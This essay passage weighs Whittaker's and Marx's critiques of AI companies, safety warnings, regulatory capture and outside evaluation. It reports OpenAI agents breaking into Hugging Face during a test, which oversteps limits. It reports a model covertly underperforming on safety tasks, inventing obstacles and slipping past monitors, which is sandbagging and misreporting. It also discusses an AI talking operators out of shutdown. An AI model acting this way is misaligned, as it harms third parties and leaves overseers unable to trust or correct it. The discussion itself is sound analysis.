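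In *Hyperscale*, Marx argues for limits on data centres and accuses technology companies of draining energy and resources from vulnerable communities to meet doubtful demand. In his newsletter, Disconnect, he calls building on this scale "inherently unsustainable" and says the book follows attempts to fight back in different parts of the world. He wants technology that puts the public good before shareholders. The book's publisher describes environmental disaster as a greater threat than "AI overlords". Residents who oppose a data centre on these grounds do not have to show that it will process anyone's personal data.

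Whittaker and Marx both oppose big tech's power, but their remedies can conflict. A government that replaces Amazon with a national cloud becomes less dependent on the United States but gains power over the servers its citizens use. Whittaker distrusts states as well as companies, and Signal would need its encryption on a public server as much as on Amazon's. A messaging service with users worldwide also cannot depend on one country's cloud. Conversely, Confer could meet many of Whittaker's privacy objections without satisfying Marx, because it could still use as much electricity as any other chatbot.

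Donations could pay for services beyond messaging if each extra user costs little. Signal passes on short messages and does not have to store them for long. Wikipedia, also funded mainly by donations, can serve the same page to millions of readers. But a chatbot has to compute each answer separately, and training a leading model costs far more. By LessWrong's estimate, a single one-gigawatt data centre campus costs nearly 1,200 times what Signal spent in 2024. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that relied on donations, and in 2019 it set up a company to raise money for compute.

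A charity could more plausibly run an open-weight model that someone else had trained, for people such as journalists who need confidentiality. Search engines and cloud services would probably need public money, which is closer to Marx's approach than to Signal's. Signal's dependence on Amazon suggests that such services would be hard to build outside the existing industry.

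## Why they distrust AI safety led by the industry

If services outside the industry stay small, most people will depend on public rules and on the AI companies' own restraint. Marx and Whittaker distrust both as long as the companies have a large say in them. They argue that talk of existential risk advertises the product's power, draws attention away from present harms and encourages rules that favour the largest firms. They also argue that companies answerable to investors cannot police themselves. They often combine these arguments, but a reader can accept one without accepting the others.

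### Warnings as advertising

Whittaker made the advertising argument most clearly in *Intelligence as Concentration of Power* (Fritz, 2024), an interview for the art magazine springerin. She called talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "ghost stories" that are "effectively advertisements for a technology that only a handful of companies have". She suggested that every military would want a hyper-destructive system. She declined to judge whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believes his own warnings. Her claim is about how companies use fear, so it could hold even if every warning is sincere.

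Marx (2026) put it more bluntly in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, writing on 16 September that stories of "rogue" agents and predictions of disaster attract press coverage and impress potential investors, and that the companies' environmental damage is the greater threat. The news site Zeteo paired his essay with one by Nate Soares, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is real. The same day, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who predict extinction mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

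The argument began with Jacob Coxon's resignation. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September he posted that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that neither company was acting responsibly. The post drew over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion.

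The content of the warnings does not fit the advertising theory very well, although the timing does. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which seems unlikely to attract shareholders. Coxon had quit, and Soares has no model to sell. Whittaker could reply that companies profit from outsiders' warnings too, and she may be right. But a warning that helps sell a product can still describe a real danger, which it would be unwise to ignore.

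Events in 2026 are better evidence about the danger than anyone's motives. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. This intrusion reached another company's computers, although Marx's quotation marks around "rogue" suggest that he doubts such stories. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, still sees the attack as a sign of harm to come, though he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

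OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) is even harder to read as an advertisement. Staff had noticed the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as work on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10 percent of the graded items on the safety tasks and about 16 percent on the others, and did not disclose that it was doing worse work. The gap was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thinks that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. This is far less serious than extinction, but a model that quietly does safety research badly would undermine companies' hopes of using AI for much of that work.

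Timnit Gebru gave Marx another reason for suspicion in January 2023, in the *Tech Won't Save Us* episode *Don't Fall for the AI Hype*. If people believe that a system has a will of its own, she said, they pay less attention to whoever built and released it. Marx agreed that companies could use this to shift the blame. Shifting the blame has not worked so far in the Hugging Face case. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI*.

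### The dispute over Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, whose Toronto group built AlexNet, left Google in May 2023 to warn that AI could outgrow human control. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker said she found this "autumn-years redemption tour" disappointing. She had not seen Hinton at the rallies when she was organising at Google, or supporting Gebru and Margaret Mitchell when the company forced them out. When Hinton remarked that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving, she answered that it may be easier but is no more effective. Employees who stay can stop a project by withholding their labour together.

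Whittaker also objected to Hinton's remark on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. She took him to mean that discrimination and insecure work are not existential for a rich man, while a machine that displaced men like him would be. This is a fair criticism of how Hinton ranked the harms, but neither it nor his absence from the rallies affects whether his forecast is correct.

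On the forecast itself, Whittaker said there was no evidence that large models have "the spark of consciousness", and that people can still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument does not depend on consciousness. He told the Guardian, in an interview quoted in Marx's newsletter Disconnect, that he knew of no case in which less intelligent things control more intelligent ones, and that a system that can talk to people can make them do things. Such a system might talk its operators out of unplugging it. A company also may not want to switch off a system its customers rely on.

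Marx responded to Hinton's claims about AI's capabilities in *Don't listen to the 'godfather of AI'* (Marx, 2023), writing that ChatGPT's convincing text did not put it anywhere near being able to think. In Disconnect in October 2024, after Hinton won a Nobel Prize, Marx compared him with the users of ELIZA, a simple program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA understood nothing, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Researchers now call this tendency to overestimate a program's understanding the ELIZA effect.

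The ELIZA effect is a good reason to distrust the impression that a conversation leaves, but it cannot explain away a finished task. Whether an agent got into a computer does not depend on how anyone felt while chatting with it. In the notes to *AI Hype Enters Its Geopolitics Era w/ Timnit Gebru* (Marx, 2025), Marx still described the companies' big promises as failing to materialise. By September 2026, Axios was reporting great leaps within a year in AI's autonomy, its skill at hacking and its ability to speed up AI research. Marx's case against Hinton relied on the technology staying weak, and that assumption has held up badly.

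### Longtermism and present harms

Before ChatGPT appeared, Marx was already criticising longtermism, the philosophy behind some of these warnings. Longtermists give the far future great weight largely because so many people may live in it. If a trillion people could be born should humanity survive, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, more than most charities could hope to save today. This result depends almost entirely on a guess about the number of future people.

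On 20 October 2022 Marx discussed longtermism with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, in the *Tech Won't Save Us* episode "Don't Fall for the Longtermism Sales Pitch". According to the episode notes, longtermism and effective altruism, a movement to do good by calculation, will not solve the real problems people face. "The Dangerous Ideology of the Tech Elite", another episode with Torres, accuses longtermism of helping billionaires justify ignoring present crises while they accumulate wealth and pursue space colonisation. In January 2023 Marx told Gebru that the people promoting longtermism were "incredibly disconnected" from everyday problems.

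Torres and Gebru later grouped longtermism with six related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objects that the label covers people who agree on very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI built with today's knowledge to wipe out humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants everyone to build it "as fast and aggressively as they can" (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*). Attributing both men's views to the same ideology does little to explain why they disagree.

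People can also worry about Hubinger's estimate without accepting longtermism. In a world of eight billion people, a 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years means an expected 800 million deaths, mostly of people alive now. The estimate may be far too high, but that is a dispute about evidence, and Marx's objection to longtermism does not help to settle it.

In her Slate interview, Whittaker also focuses on present harms. The notes to the episode, which first aired on 12 May 2023, place the real fight on the picket lines of the Hollywood writers' strike rather than in a war with Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films (Slate, 2023). In the extracts that Belshaw reproduces, Whittaker says that AI already threatens low-wage workers, disabled people and others with little power, and that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world"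 implies that harm to everyone else does not count until then. Her complaint about priorities is persuasive, but an extinction would also kill the people she wants to protect, and poor people usually have the fewest defences in a disaster.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether attention to distant risks crowds out concern about present ones. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about AI catastrophe, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which worried them more in any case. Axios describes a similar pattern outside the experiments, with Americans turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before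 talk of extinction reached the mainstream.

These results count against Whittaker's claim as it applies to the public, but they are weaker evidence about governments, whose staff and time are limited. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that political attention has focused on speculative systems, and cites American proposals for models above a certain amount of compute and a British taskforce on extreme risks. But its third example, the European Union's AI Act, also regulates present harms. To show that concern about superintelligence displaces action on present harms, a critic would need to find a bill on hiring software or facial recognition that failed because legislators were busy with superintelligence.

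Some writers don't think people have to choose between the two kinds of danger. In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Garrison Lovely accepts that AI poses existential risks, including extreme disruption of the labour market, and concludes that managing them means taking on the industry's concentrated power. He shares much of Whittaker's politics, but he starts from a fear of existential risk, which she calls a distraction.

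Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take another position between the camps in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Unlike Marx, they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they do not assume, as Hubinger does, that automating AI research will end in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they think that people and organisations will set the pace of change, so they recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence. This advice is useful even to people who disagree about the risk of extinction, because a hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal or a runaway AI agent.

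### Rules that favour the largest firms

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them so that the rules benefit them instead. They may press for weak rules or for strict ones that only a rich company can afford to follow. Whittaker and Marx have better evidence of pressure for weak rules than for strict ones. Altman and more than 350 other executives and experts had compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A week later, in June 2023, Whittaker told Context there was a risk that the industry would have too much influence over attempts to regulate it. OpenAI had meanwhile lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act, and Fritz notes that the draft then under discussion did not class ChatGPT as "high-risk".

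Gebru had described the tactic to Marx that January. She said companies wanted exceptions for general-purpose models so that OpenAI could promote its system as almost godlike, tell customers not to use it for anything risky, and leave them liable if they did. Whittaker similarly told Fritz that companies talk publicly about terrifying future systems, but treat existing products separately when dealing with regulators and warn them that regulation stifles innovation. Money supports the effort, and in the Futurist Summit's *Transcript*, Whittaker speaks of billions of dollars in lobbying by the big technology companies.

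Andreessen warned against overly strict rules in 2023. According to Meyer, he feared that the regulation requested by worried executives could create a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Whittaker would not accept his remedy, because she thinks scrapping the rules would leave the same companies in charge. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she repeats that open-source AI does not challenge concentration.

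In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the leading AI laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block a risky training run, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

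Sacks is right that Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but not all the measures would help it. The waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because its strongest model would be the first to trigger the delay, and rivals could use the time to catch up. Compulsory testing would be harder on newcomers, which would have to pay for it before they had many customers, while a large company can spread the cost over billions of dollars in sales. Much therefore depends on the law's threshold. If the law covers only companies that already spend billions on training, it will hardly affect start-ups. But if the threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, the law will gradually cover smaller firms.

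Whittaker could object that none of the plan's measures would limit the data that companies collect about people, a criticism Sacks would not share. Both object to industry influence, but she wants laws that cut into the companies' revenue, while he used the charge of capture to oppose new restrictions. Choosing between those aims requires knowing who would pay for each rule and who would enforce it, which an accusation of capture does not establish.

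### Companies as their own inspectors

Whittaker doesn't trust the industry to police itself because of its financial incentives. She told Fritz that a single training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes the need for a return "very pressing". According to Meyer, when she was asked about good uses of AI at a Berlin conference in June 2023, she said that they would require large changes to the companies' incentives. She told Fast Company that when she worked at Google, she realised after the petition against its drone contract that she would eventually be pushed out, because "you don't mess with the money like that".

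Her opponents largely agree with her on this point. In March 2026 Hinton said that technology companies care more about short-term profits than about where AI is heading (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). Coxon, who fears extinction, makes a version of the same argument in complaining that the laboratories are racing each other.

OpenAI's report on its underperforming model complicates the claim a little, because the company investigated its own product and published an embarrassing result. But outsiders cannot tell what else it found and kept private. The report also points to a problem that honest intentions would not solve, since OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour they were meant to catch.

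The two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have recently given outside evaluators inside access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

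These terms are much better than a company evaluating its own models. METR can publish a finding that Anthropic dislikes, and readers will at least know that it came from outside the company. But a bank examiner has legal powers, and the bank cannot choose a different examiner. METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, much as university researchers rely on companies for compute. A delay could also matter a good deal if a report covers a model the company is about to release.

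Whittaker had anticipated arrangements like these. She told Fritz that openness without the power to act on what it reveals "is a flex", a display of strength by whoever grants it. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw can tell the public, but the company still decides whether to release the model. Amodei's proposed law would partly meet this objection by requiring evaluators and letting the government block training. But it would also give the companies a strong reason to influence the officials who hold that power.

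She wants pressure to come from outside both the companies and the government. She told Context that for regulation to be meaningful, the people AI is most likely to harm need to organise and press their own demands. She pointed to the Hollywood writers and actors who wanted limits on AI in their workplaces. The writers won some limits in their contract that September. Their union had leverage because the studios needed scripts. The people whose systems an escaped agent might attack have no such leverage over its developer, and most of them will not know they are at risk until they are attacked.
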